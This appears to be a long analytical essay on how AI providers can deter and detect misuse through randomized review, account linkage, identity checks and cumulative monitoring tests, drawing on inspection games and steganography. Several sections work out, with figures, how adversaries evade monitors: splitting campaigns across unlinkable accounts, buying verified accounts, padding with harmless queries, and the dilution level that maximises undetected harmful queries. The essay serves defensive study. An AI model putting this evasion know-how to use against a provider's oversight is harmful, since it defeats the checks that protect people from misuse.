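An inspector does better by making a binding commitment to an inspection rate. In Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, the inspector can announce the inspection probabilities, but the other player can hardly announce a plan to cheat after promising to obey. At the equilibrium rate, that player is indifferent between cheating and obeying, so committing to inspect very slightly more often makes obeying the better choice.

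Under the payoffs in the table, without committing to a review rate, the provider loses 1 on average, because the adversary runs the campaign one time in ten and an unreviewed campaign does harm of 10. If the provider commits to reviewing slightly more than two-thirds of the time, the adversary stays away, and the provider loses only the slightly more than 2/3 that it spends on review.

In the game with many periods, von Stengel finds that a violator who faces a committed inspector obeys as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection, the violator cheats in every remaining period, up to the intended number of violations. A provider that announced a monthly quota of reviews and let users see when it was used up would invite the same behaviour. Reviewing each query with a fixed probability avoids this problem because there is no quota to use up.

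The promise works only if the other side believes it. Maschler's inspector uses something like a roulette wheel, whose odds anyone can verify. Providers publish no review rates, so they have made no promise an adversary could check. An outside auditor could confirm a published rate without revealing which queries people had read. But publishing would help only a provider whose true detection probability is above G/(G + L) and higher than adversaries suspect. A provider that reviews very few queries may be better off not publishing, although a shrewd adversary could take the silence as a sign of a low rate.

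Keeping the promise is also difficult. If it works, reviewers find nothing for months, and eventually a manager will ask why the company still employs them. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies an inspector who has made no promise and faces a hidden risk that comes and goes, such as a software flaw that criminals exploit until someone patches it. Every catch proves that the risk is present. Monitoring without a catch makes the risk look less likely, and an inspector who stops monitoring learns nothing.

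They compare inspectors who use past detections in different ways. One inspects only when the harm expected today justifies the cost, and in the long run does no better than an inspector who ignores past detections. This inspector stops looking when all seems safe, so misses the danger when it returns, and violators cheat just often enough to keep the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Another inspector also values what an inspection can teach, and keeps some monitoring going even when the immediate harm would not justify it. Violators who know this cheat less, so inspecting to learn provides some of the deterrence that a commitment to inspect would.

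Che and colleagues find that the benefit disappears when violators can see the same record of detections as the inspector. This is a reason for providers to keep reviewing a small random sample during quiet periods, and to be careful about publishing each detection as it happens.

### Random or predictable, announced or secret

Announcing how often inspections happen is different from announcing when they happen. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator who commits to a schedule for inspecting a firm whose quality drifts over time and depends on its effort. A firm that knows the date can work harder just before it and ease off afterwards. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working, the cheapest schedule is random with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of an inspection tomorrow is the same however long ago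 the last one was. If the regulator mainly wants information, regular reviews are better, because a random inspection may come so soon after the previous one that there is little new to learn.

When both purposes matter, the best schedule gives each firm a "holiday" after an inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms and puts the rest into a pool for random inspection. A holiday makes sense for a restaurant or an airline, but the constant rate is safer against a patient adversary. If they knew that a cleared account would go unread for a month, they would behave well until the review and start the campaign the next day.

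Predictable inspection sometimes gives the most compliance. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find one such case, in which the inspected party reports its own lapses and the inspector suspends regular visits while a reported lapse lasts. A bank that tells its AI provider about misuse by employees might fit that model, but someone planning an attack will not report themselves.

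Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) examines secrecy by comparing students preparing for an exam with drivers deciding whether to speed. Suppose there are ten roads and one police car, and drivers slow down if they think there is at least a 20% chance of meeting it. If the police choose a road at random and keep it secret, the chance is 10% on every road and nobody slows down. If they announce the road, everyone on that road slows down. With three cars, secrecy raises the chance to 30% on every road and slows all the traffic, whereas announcing the locations slows drivers on only three roads. Varas and colleagues summarise Lazear as concluding that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

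A provider with few reviewers might therefore do better to announce that it reviews a large share of queries about dangerous biology than to spread the same reviewers thinly over everything. The comparison with drivers is imperfect because an adversary can try to disguise a biology query as something else, while a driver cannot make one road look like another. The adversary can also learn from the announcement which queries are worth disguising.

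Police can also concentrate their effort for a while and then move it. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that irregular bursts of intense enforcement can be part of the best strategy, and find support for the theory in Belgian police data on speeding. As with the ten roads, a high chance of being caught on some days may deter more people than a low chance every day. But this works on people who have to drive that day, and a provider cannot expect as much from it because a patient adversary can wait until the crackdown is over.

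### Adversaries who return with a new disguise

In the models so far, except the one about the firm with its trucks, detection ends the game. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can redesign its violation after being caught. The regulator first commits to a detection technology, and the firm then decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the harm, the firm can pay for a modified version, which the regulator has to detect afresh. Sanctions are capped. The firm may comply fully, do harm until the regulator recognises it and then stop, or redesign repeatedly.

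Better monitoring can make a firm stop when caught instead of continuing to redesign, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm.

Suppose, for example, that a new disguise costs a fraudster $1,000 and brings in $200 a week until the provider recognises it. Cutting the average life of a disguise from twenty weeks to ten doubles the number of cases that reviewers handle in a year, but the fraudster keeps devising new disguises and victims lose as much as before. The fraudster gives up only when the average falls below five weeks, because a disguise then no longer earns back its $1,000. If AI tools cut the cost of a disguise to $200, the provider would have to recognise it within a week. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the threshold rises when the firm can use AI to make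 redesign cheaper.

A law article on the same framework, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, distinguishes detecting a violation from recognising a new pattern of conduct, and argues that slow recognition lets the redesigning continue. It extends the argument from antitrust to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. These are closer to the fraud AI providers face than to a biological attack, where the harm may come all at once at the end of a single campaign. Against such an attack, forcing the adversary to start again could help even below the threshold, because each delay gives investigators more time.

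Jin and colleagues add that when there are too few people to check everything the AI flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Suppose a service gets 10 million queries a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 1,000 flagged queries a day. A monitor that flags half of the harmful queries and 0.1% of the harmless ones produces about 10,050 flags. Reviewers read about a tenth of them and see about 5 harmful queries. If an improved monitor flags 90 of the harmful queries with the same false-positive rate, they see about 9. If the monitor instead still flags half of the harmful queries but has half the false-positive rate, they see about 10.

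### Adversaries who do not fear punishment

Many people doubt that deterrence applies to the adversaries who matter most. Unlike a fraudster, who may weigh gains against losses, someone who wants to kill thousands for a cause may welcome prison or death. If so, *L* in the condition above is zero, G/(G + L) equals 1, and only certain detection will deter them.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models arms control with three kinds of treaty partner: those who will comply anyway, those who will violate anyway, and "deterrables", who comply only if they fear detection. The verifying country does not know which kind it faces, so it has to set its detection threshold according to how likely each kind is. An AI provider's users could be divided in the same way. Of 100 people who would start a campaign if there were no review, perhaps 60 are deterrable, and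 a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter them. The other 40 start anyway, and the provider catches about half of them, while the rest get everything they asked for.

The usual reply is that people willing to die still want to avoid failure. Cowen (2006), an economist writing about terrorism as theatre, argues that terrorist groups need spectacle to motivate their members and sustain the organisation. A plot that ends with a banned account and a few arrests provides no spectacle, and it may also expose other members and waste years of work. These losses all belong in *L*. If a group valued them at a tenth of the value of success, a detection probability above 91% would deter it.

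Ideological adversaries can also choose between methods. Suppose that another plan, allowing for its own chance of failure, is worth a quarter as much to them as a successful campaign. Even if they had no fear of punishment, they would abandon the AI model once *P* passed 75%, because the other plan would then be worth more to them on average. The provider would have deterred them from using its service, but the other plan might still kill people.

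This reply is persuasive for organised groups, which have members to lose and other things they could be doing. It is weaker for someone acting alone who has only one plan and would accept a very small chance of success. Such a person would still begin at Greenblatt's 99.4%, so the provider would have to rely on interdiction.

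## What changes when a campaign is split across accounts

The figures so far are based on the assumption that the first detection ends the campaign. That is true if the adversary has one account, but if they have twenty and the provider finds only one, the campaign continues on the other nineteen.

Splitting the queries across accounts does not in itself make detection less likely. When software picks queries for review at random, each has the same chance of reaching a reviewer whichever account sent it. As long as reviewers judge each query by itself, the chance that they read and recognise at least one is 1 − (1 − rs)^k, however many accounts the adversary uses. Splitting does change how much of the campaign a ban removes.

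### Bans as a tax

Suppose a campaign needs 1,000 queries, and reviewers read 1% of traffic and recognise half of the harmful queries they read. The adversary uses one account until the provider bans it, then opens another. The expected number of bans is *k* × *r* × *s* = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5. The probability of detecting the adversary at least once is 99.3%, but the adversary still gets all 1,000 answers, using about six accounts on average, because review happens after each answer is delivered.

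Without linkage between accounts, a ban adds to the cost of the campaign but doesn't end it. At $20 an account, the five replacements cost $100, which would do little to deter the adversary in the earlier example, who valued success at $100,000. Reading every query would lead to 500 bans and cost the adversary $10,000, still only a tenth of the value of success. At the original review rate, each account would have to cost about $17,000 for all six to cost more than success was worth.

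The same cost could make petty fraud unprofitable. An account lasts 200 queries on average, so if each account costs $20, a fraudster who earns less than ten cents a query loses money.

Many online services try to make new accounts costly by sending a code to the user's phone, but these codes can be bought. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025: $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, five replacement phone checks come to $1.30. These figures cover social networks, shops and similar platforms, and an AI subscription would cost extra. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

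### The linkage probability

Catching one account can sometimes lead the provider to the others, for instance because the same person paid for them. Let *q* be the probability that, when reviewers catch a query, the provider finds and closes all of the campaign's accounts. Each query then ends the campaign with probability *rsq*, and the chance that the provider stops the campaign before it is complete is

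P(campaign) = 1 − (1 − rsq)^k

For the same campaign of 1,000 queries:

| Linkage probability (*q*) | Chance of stopping the campaign | Review rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.3% | 0.60% |
| 50% | 92% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 63% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 39% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 22% | 12% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | No rate is enough |

In every row except the first, the provider stops far fewer campaigns than the 99.3% in which its reviewers could catch something. The review rate, the recognition probability and the linkage probability affect the result only through their product, so doubling *q* has the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers.

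The number of banned accounts is a misleading measure of success when a campaign is split across accounts. With perfect linkage between the accounts, one catch ends the campaign, but with no linkage reviewers make about five catches and still don't stop it.

The formula treats every catch as a new chance to find the other accounts, with the same odds each time. The provider would stop more campaigns than the formula predicts if investigators who had already caught four similar accounts were more likely to notice the resemblance at the fifth. It would stop fewer if some adversaries keep their accounts properly separate and others don't. Suppose each catch has a 40% chance of leading to the other accounts in half of all campaigns, and no chance in the rest. The average *q* is still 20%, but the provider stops 43% of campaigns instead of 63%, and more review could never raise that above 50%.

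### Reading whole accounts

Splitting a campaign can also lower *s*, because reviewers who open one account see less of the context. A provider that relied on context might pick 1% of accounts at random and read everything in them. This would miss most campaigns that use one account, because each account has a 99% chance of not being picked.

Splitting a campaign raises the chance that reviewers open at least one of its accounts, but leaves less evidence in each. Suppose a reviewer would always recognise the campaign if all 1,000 queries were in one account, but would recognise only 50% of accounts with 100 queries, 2% of those with ten and 0.01% of those with one.

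| Accounts | Queries in each | Chance that reviewers open at least one | Chance that they open and recognise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 63% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

An adversary who splits the campaign across ten accounts is more likely to lose at least one than an adversary who uses a single account, but one who splits it across a thousand is almost safe. Randomly sampling single queries would do better than any of these rows for about the same amount of reading, even if reviewers recognised only 1% of harmful queries out of context. At that rate, they would catch at least one harmful query 9.5% of the time. Reading whole accounts is worthwhile when reviewers can tell almost nothing from single queries.

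Greenblatt's suggestion of sampling a few queries from every user works differently, because each new account adds more reviews. In the earlier example, reading three queries per account caught a single-account campaign 87.5% of the time. If the adversary splits 1,000 queries across 100 accounts, reviewers at the same quota read 300 queries and catch 87 or 88 of the accounts. A fixed quota per account therefore discourages splitting, provided that reviewers can recognise a harmful query on its own.

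### The limit for a monitor that sees only requests

An adversary might be able to split some projects into pieces so small that ordinary users also ask for each one. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work out how well even an ideal monitor could deal with such projects. They consider tasks that the provider's model refuses outright and that the adversary's own weaker model cannot complete alone but can break into permissible requests.

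There are two ways to group requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can tell belong together, for example from the account or the timing. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers all reach the same party, and the danger depends on these coalitions. An adversary with twenty accounts that the provider cannot connect is one coalition spread over twenty linkable groups, while a login that several people share is one linkable group that may contain several coalitions.

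Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. The accounts could belong to one person or to three strangers. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on those records has to treat the cases alike. A more capable model reading the same text would have the same problem, because nothing in the text shows who will combine the answers.

A monitor can still block some of these requests and accept that it will refuse harmless users too. Sun and colleagues give their ideal monitor a complete memory and exact knowledge of what each request would supply. It cannot tell which of several requests for the same piece comes from the adversary, who tries each piece once. They prove that the lowest possible rate of attack success is then

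attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

During a campaign, the monitor blocks an average of *B* harmless requests for the same pieces. It would have to block *D* such requests to stop every attack. Each harmful task has a piece that the fewest harmless users request, and *D* is the sum of those lowest numbers across the tasks.

Suppose there is one harmful task with three pieces. Besides the adversary, four harmless users ask for the first piece, ten for the second and twenty for the third. Withholding any one piece spoils the task, so the monitor should withhold the first, which the fewest harmless users want, and *D* is 4. Blocking every request for that piece stops the attack and turns away four harmless users. Blocking each request with probability one half turns away two on average and lets the attack succeed half the time. No rule can do better, because the monitor cannot distinguish the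 adversary's request from the other four and must block all five with the same probability.

In a larger example, Sun and colleagues use 91 tasks made of 365 pieces, with one harmless request for each piece. *D* is then 91, and reducing attack success to zero means refusing 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.93%. Fewer refusals would be enough if several tasks needed the same piece, since blocking that piece could stop all of them.

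When there are many tasks, the monitor should also make a single random decision covering all of them. If it protected each of ten tasks half the time but decided separately for each, an adversary who would accept any of the ten would get at least one 99.9% of the time. With one decision for all ten, the adversary would succeed 50% of the time.

Those refusals affect only people who ask for the same pieces. If their requests are one in 10,000 of all traffic, refusing a quarter of them blocks one request in 40,000. But the refused users may mostly belong to one group, such as security engineers, who would find the service close to useless for part of their work.

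Defence becomes much cheaper when ordinary users are recognisable. Suppose that a software company asks for one of the pieces every week from the same account, while the adversary arrives through a new account each time. The monitor can let the familiar group through and block the first request from any unfamiliar one. In Sun and colleagues' data, stopping every attack this way costs 0.80% of the harmless requests if those for each piece keep coming from one stable group. If harmless users also arrive through new accounts, it costs 17.54%. A provider willing to refuse 1% could therefore stop every attack in the first situation, but could protect each task only about 6% of the time in the second. Sun and colleagues also prove that, if harmless and harmful requests look alike and the adversary can keep trying, success becomes almost certain at any fixed low rate of wrongful refusals. (Their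 experiments with practical monitors come later.)

Human reviewers who read the same records afterwards face the same problem. If harmless users who send similar requests outnumber the adversary's accounts ten to one, reviewers who ban every sender will ban ten innocent people for each of those accounts. If they ban nobody, *s* is zero for those queries, so raising the review rate has no effect.

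However, the theorem applies only if every piece of a project has harmless lookalikes. It does not cover a project with even one unmistakably harmful step, and nobody has shown how many of the worst projects it does cover. The provider may also have evidence from outside the requests, such as proof of identity, payment records or knowledge of what someone did with the answers.

### Bans as lost time

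Even when a ban does not stop a campaign, replacing the account takes time, and some people abandon projects that take too long. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its risk model on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in this paper concerns an imaginary developer and novices who each have less than $30,000 to spend.

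The model has these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *V* | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time (*t*) that novices will invest | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI model | Experts on the threat |
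| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time *t* with an unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| *Q* | Harmful requests per day to an unprotected model | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(n) | Extra time needed to get *n* requests past the safeguards | Tests by people paid to evade them |

The yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage from each success, times the chance of success averaged over how long novices persist. Without an AI model, and with a protected one, it is

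R_none = aV ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aV ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

(The paper prints p_pre in the first of these formulas, apparently by mistake, since the risk is meant to be that of a world without the model.) The uplift is the difference:

U = R_post − R_none

The remaining equation shows how the safeguards work:

p_post(n/Q + E(n)) = p_pre(n/Q)

A novice with an unprotected model needs *n*/*Q* days to make *n* requests. With safeguards, the same requests take E(n) days longer, but once the novice has made them, the chance of success is the same as with the unprotected model.

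E(n) includes the time lost to bans. Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer lets them keep their accounts, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to replace the account to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try. The five bans in the earlier example add ten days to the campaign if each replacement takes two days, and fifteen weeks if each takes three weeks.

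Whether that matters depends on f(t), the distribution of how long adversaries keep trying before they give up. Patient adversaries shift this distribution towards longer times, so fewer give up before they get past the safeguards. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. Finishing takes 30 days with an unprotected model, 180 days with a protected one and two years without a model.

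| | Would spend 30 days | Would spend 180 days | Would spend two years | Extra successes per year, unprotected model | Extra successes per year, protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient novices | 70% | 20% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Patient adversaries | 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The safeguards remove 77% of the uplift for impatient adversaries but only 14% for patient ones. The model gives patient adversaries less uplift, because many of them would have finished without it, but they still succeed 0.9 times a year with the safeguards in place, compared with 0.2 for impatient adversaries.

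The equations have no term for an arrest, or for a ban that closes every account at once. They therefore describe a provider that doesn't link accounts, although the imaginary developer does report the worst cases to the authorities. If a provider links accounts well, the model will understate the protection. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can choose cautious values. They assume, for example, that novices will make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that novices gain nothing by making more requests in a day.

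They also simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards, in which someone publishes a method that gets any request answered and novices who are partway through their attempts speed up. With the example values, the yearly risk takes three months to pass the developer's threshold. The developer has promised to correct dangerous deployments within one month, by restricting access if necessary, which would be soon enough. But the simulation assumes that the new method does not change when people begin their attempts. Patient adversaries could have been waiting for such a method, and if many of them began at once, the risk would pass the threshold sooner.

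Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the adversary might finish before the developer could react. Bans would also cause little delay, because at the review rate in the earlier example, a campaign of ten queries would lead to an average of 0.05 bans.

### Identity checks and the price of a new account

An identity check can make a banned account harder to replace and can reveal that two accounts belong to the same person. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, anyone who wants certain models or features may have to show a physical government ID and sometimes take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

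An earlier version of the rule was less of an obstacle to a patient adversary. Singh (2025) reported that one ID could then verify an organisation every 90 days. If a ban did not also bar the ID, someone who needed five replacements could have obtained them by waiting 450 days. Under the present rule, waiting does not help. Each replacement needs another person's document, so five replacements would require recruiting five people, each of whom is a potential witness.

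Requiring identity documents makes accounts more expensive, but adversaries can still buy them. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high cost of phone verification in Japan and Australia partly to photo ID rules, but verification still cost less than $5 in both countries. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a seller offering social media accounts that had already passed a national identity check.

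Identity checks could have a larger effect on linkage. If they raised *q* from 5% to 50%, the provider in the earlier example would stop 92% of campaigns instead of 22%, with no extra review. The provider would also have a name to give the police, which would increase what the adversary stands to lose.

These gains depend on who has to be verified. OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. Anthropic added an ID requirement to its privacy policy in June 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the requirement was for a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. A check that follows a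 flag misses accounts that are never flagged. Requiring ID for the most dangerous capabilities would cover those accounts too, and most users would not have to verify.

Providers can also look for links between accounts in what people write. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that grouping related requests across accounts recovers some of these links, though the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match accounts to people. Their system uses language models to summarise what each account reveals about its owner, search for similar accounts and compare the closest candidates.

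One test split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts, a year apart, and hid the later parts among 10,000 candidates. The system matched a third of the users at a setting where 99% of its matches were correct. Across the tests, it found up to 68% of the true matches at a setting where 90% of its matches were correct.

Matching accounts is harder on a large service because adversaries' accounts are rare. When only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system found about 9% of the matches at 90% accuracy. If *q* were 9%, the provider would stop 36% of the 1,000-query campaigns.

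Even 9% may be too high an estimate for a campaign split into many small accounts. In another test by Lermen and colleagues, using discussions of films, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. At 90% accuracy, one match in ten is also wrong, so a provider that acted on every match would ban some innocent people.

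All of these methods reduce users' privacy somewhat. A system that can link an adversary's accounts can also link those of a dissident or an abuse survivor, and Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use it that way. Identity checks also create a store of passport and face images. An outside company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies for Anthropic, which can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's data retention policies. The US Government Accountability Office has warned about so much identity data being concentrated with such vendors, and the governor of Wisconsin vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 over similar worries, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

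Identity checks also shut out some legitimate users. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, rejects expired ones and does not let its staff override a failed result. A student with an expired passport may lose access to a model that an adversary with a borrowed document can still use.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that people can still cooperate when new identities are free if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned a reputation. Blocking the first request from an unfamiliar account, as in Sun and colleagues' example, is a form of such dues, and it treats an honest newcomer the same as an adversary with a replacement account.

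An entry fee would let the provider trust newcomers sooner, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it excludes people who have little to gain from joining. A $50 fee might keep out a curious schoolchild, while an adversary with six accounts would pay $300 in total.

Friedman and Resnick also discuss free pseudonyms that nobody can replace, and describe a way to issue them with standard encryption. An AI provider could permanently ban such a pseudonym without learning whose it was. Somebody would still have to make sure each person received only one, and the provider would have no name to give the police.

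## What changes when a campaign is slow or diluted with harmless queries

An adversary who stays on one account can still slow the campaign down or mix harmless queries in with the harmful ones. Neither tactic changes the chance of detection if reviewers sample traffic at random at a fixed rate. That chance, P = 1 − (1 − rs)^k, depends on the number of harmful queries, k, but not on their timing. If reviewers read a random 1% of traffic and recognise half of the harmful queries they read, they detect 39% of 100-query campaigns, whether the adversary takes an afternoon or five years. Adding 900 harmless queries doesn't change that figure, because each harmful query still has a one-in-200 chance of being read and recognised.

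Slowing down can even hurt the adversary. In the earlier example, *P* fell from 99.4% to 64% when the adversary could send 80 queries while one waited for review. At one query a day and a three-day wait, the adversary sends only three more before a reviewer reacts, so *P* stays above 99%.

All this assumes that *r* stays constant. If a company keeps the same number of reviewers while its traffic doubles every year, *r* halves every year, and an adversary gains by waiting.

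### Rules that reward patience

A rate limit caps how many queries a user can send in a given time. It stops someone from finishing a campaign before reviewers can react, but a patient adversary stays under the limit.

Short memory is a bigger weakness. Suppose software flags any account that sends more than five queries about a dangerous subject within 30 days. It would flag an adversary who sends 100 in a month at the sixth query, but would never flag one who sends five a month for twenty months. Deleting records causes the same problem for a human reviewer, who may see the boat-builder's question about epoxy but can't know that an earlier one was about the keel.

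Dilution helps an adversary evade a provider that reads a fixed number of queries from each account. Suppose reviewers read 20 queries chosen at random and recognise every harmful one. If 10 of an account's 100 queries are harmful, they find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. (The figure is 90% if they never pick the same query twice.) If the adversary adds 900 harmless queries, the probability drops to 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%.

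Reviewers who read a fixed 20% of the account's queries would catch the adversary 89% of the time in both cases, but they would have to read 200 queries from the padded account instead of 20. Padding therefore either makes the campaign harder to catch or makes the provider review ten times as many queries. It can also slow the adversary down. At O'Gara's average of 300 queries a month, 1,000 queries take more than three months, although a program could send them through an API in minutes.

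Reading a fixed number of queries per account discourages an adversary from splitting a campaign across accounts, as the previous section showed, but it rewards diluting the campaign with harmless queries. Reading a fixed percentage of queries does neither. A provider could combine the two by reading at least three queries from every account and a small percentage of the rest.

### Adding up weak evidence

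Software can add up weak signs of a campaign over an account's whole history and alert reviewers when the total is high enough, so they don't have to wait for a single query that gives it away. The best-known method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician Page proposed in 1954. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the mathematician Gary Lorden's work, traces this kind of test to factory quality control, where the aim was to notice quickly when a process had changed.

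Suppose a monitor marks 10% of harmless queries as suspicious and 30% of harmful ones. A single mark proves almost nothing. But if one in ten of an account's queries is harmful, the monitor will mark 12% of that account's queries, compared with 10% for a harmless account, and over a long enough history the difference becomes detectable.

After each query the test adds a score *Z* to a running total *W*. The score is the natural logarithm of how much likelier the result is if the account is running such a campaign than if it is not. Here a mark adds ln(0.12/0.10), or 0.18, and an unmarked query subtracts 0.02. The total then becomes

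W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + Z_n)

and the test raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. Because the total never falls below zero, a year of innocent use earns the adversary no credit. The test also needs only one number per account, so it could go on working after the provider had deleted the text.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection, a tradeoff that favors the provider. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it.

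Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can do much better. Let γ be the average number of queries between false alarms, and *I* the average score per query once the campaign has begun. When γ is large, the worst-case average delay is at least about

ln(γ)/I

and CUSUM comes close to that limit. In 1986 Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure if the threshold is set to give the chosen γ. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound as a matter of saving up: each observation supplies *I* units of evidence on average, and the test needs ln(γ) of them before it can stop. That paper tries to spot the point at which a language model starts making things up. Each token (a word or part of one) supplies about 3.5 units there, so with γ at 100 the limit is 1.3 tokens. The account in the example supplies 0.0021 units per query.

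The evidence is so thin because dilution weakens it twice. If the harmful share *d* halves, the account collects half as many extra marks, and each mark also counts for about half as much, since it does less to distinguish the account from an innocent one. If the monitor marks a share *p* of harmless queries and *u* of harmful ones, then for small *d*

I ≈ d²(u − p)²/(2p(1 − p))

Halving *d* therefore cuts the evidence per query to a quarter and makes the delay about four times as long. The adversary can send about four times as many queries before the alarm, and half as large a share of them are harmful, so the AI answers about twice as many harmful queries. In general, the delay grows roughly as 1/d², and the number of harmful queries answered before the alarm grows roughly as 1/d.

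The rule breaks down at extreme dilution, so an adversary cannot rely on it to get as much as they like by diluting enough. It breaks down because Lorden's bound treats the campaign's traffic as fixed while γ grows. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an adversary who knows γ and chooses how faint to make the signal. It shows that when the signal is very weak the delay is shorter, closer to ln(γI)/I, and gives more exact formulas for the weakest signals. The table applies those formulas to the monitor above, with one false alarm per million queries and a test tuned to the right *d*.

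| Harmful share (*d*) | Average queries before the alarm | Harmful queries among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 10% | 3,100 | 310 |
| 1% | 104,000 | 1,040 |
| 0.5% | 231,000 | 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 670,000 | 670 |

The adversary does best when about one query in 200 is harmful. Diluting further backfires because the test will eventually raise a false alarm on the account anyway, and the adversary will have made fewer harmful queries by then.

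Ramtin and colleagues prove that the most damage an adversary can do before detection grows with the square root of γ, if damage is proportional to the shift in the average. To cut the maximum from 1,150 harmful queries to 115, the provider would have to accept a hundred times as many false alarms, or 1,000 a month instead of 10 on a service with 10 million monthly queries. The provider could instead improve the monitor. If it marked only 1% of harmless queries instead of 10%, the maximum would fall to about 260 with no more false alarms.

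With the weaker monitor, the test is of little use against short campaigns. If half of an account's queries are harmful, the alarm comes after about 210 queries on average, when a 100-query campaign is already over. The test is much better at limiting someone who needs thousands of answers. An adversary sending 300 queries a month would need 64 years to reach the 231,000 queries in the table, so extreme dilution is realistic only for people who can automate their traffic.

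The provider does not know *d* in advance, but this is not a serious obstacle. Lorden also analysed a version of CUSUM that tries every plausible signal strength and uses the best fit, and showed that for large γ its delay is close to the bound for each strength. I am more concerned about the baseline.

 A user who changes jobs or takes up chemistry also starts to send different queries, and the test cannot tell that change from the start of a campaign. (Tests of how padding affects real monitors come later.)

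### The square-root law

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent such as the pixels of a photograph, reached a similar result in a different way. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker found that the amount someone can safely hide across many objects grows only with the square root of the number of objects. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) extended the law to a single object and tested it on three real hiding methods.

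Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a simple counting proof that carries over easily to queries. Suppose an account sends 10,000 queries and the monitor marks 10% of harmless ones. If all the queries are harmless, the account should collect about 1,000 marks, give or take 30 by chance. If 50 are harmful, they add only about 10 marks, which nobody would notice. If 500 are harmful, they add about 100, more than three times the usual variation.

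If the account instead sends a million queries, the number of marks usually varies by 300, so 500 harmful queries are hard to detect. It would take about 5,000 to stand out as clearly as before. The adversary therefore has to send a hundred times as much traffic to hide only ten times as many harmful queries.

The same law holds for radio. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, consider a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens for any sign of a signal in the background noise. Willie can raise a false alarm or miss a real transmission. With the best possible test, the probabilities of these two errors add up to 1 − V, where *V* measures how different the signal and the noise look to him. If Alice transmits *n* symbols at power *S* and the noise has power *N*, then at low power

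V ≤ (S/2N)√(n/2)

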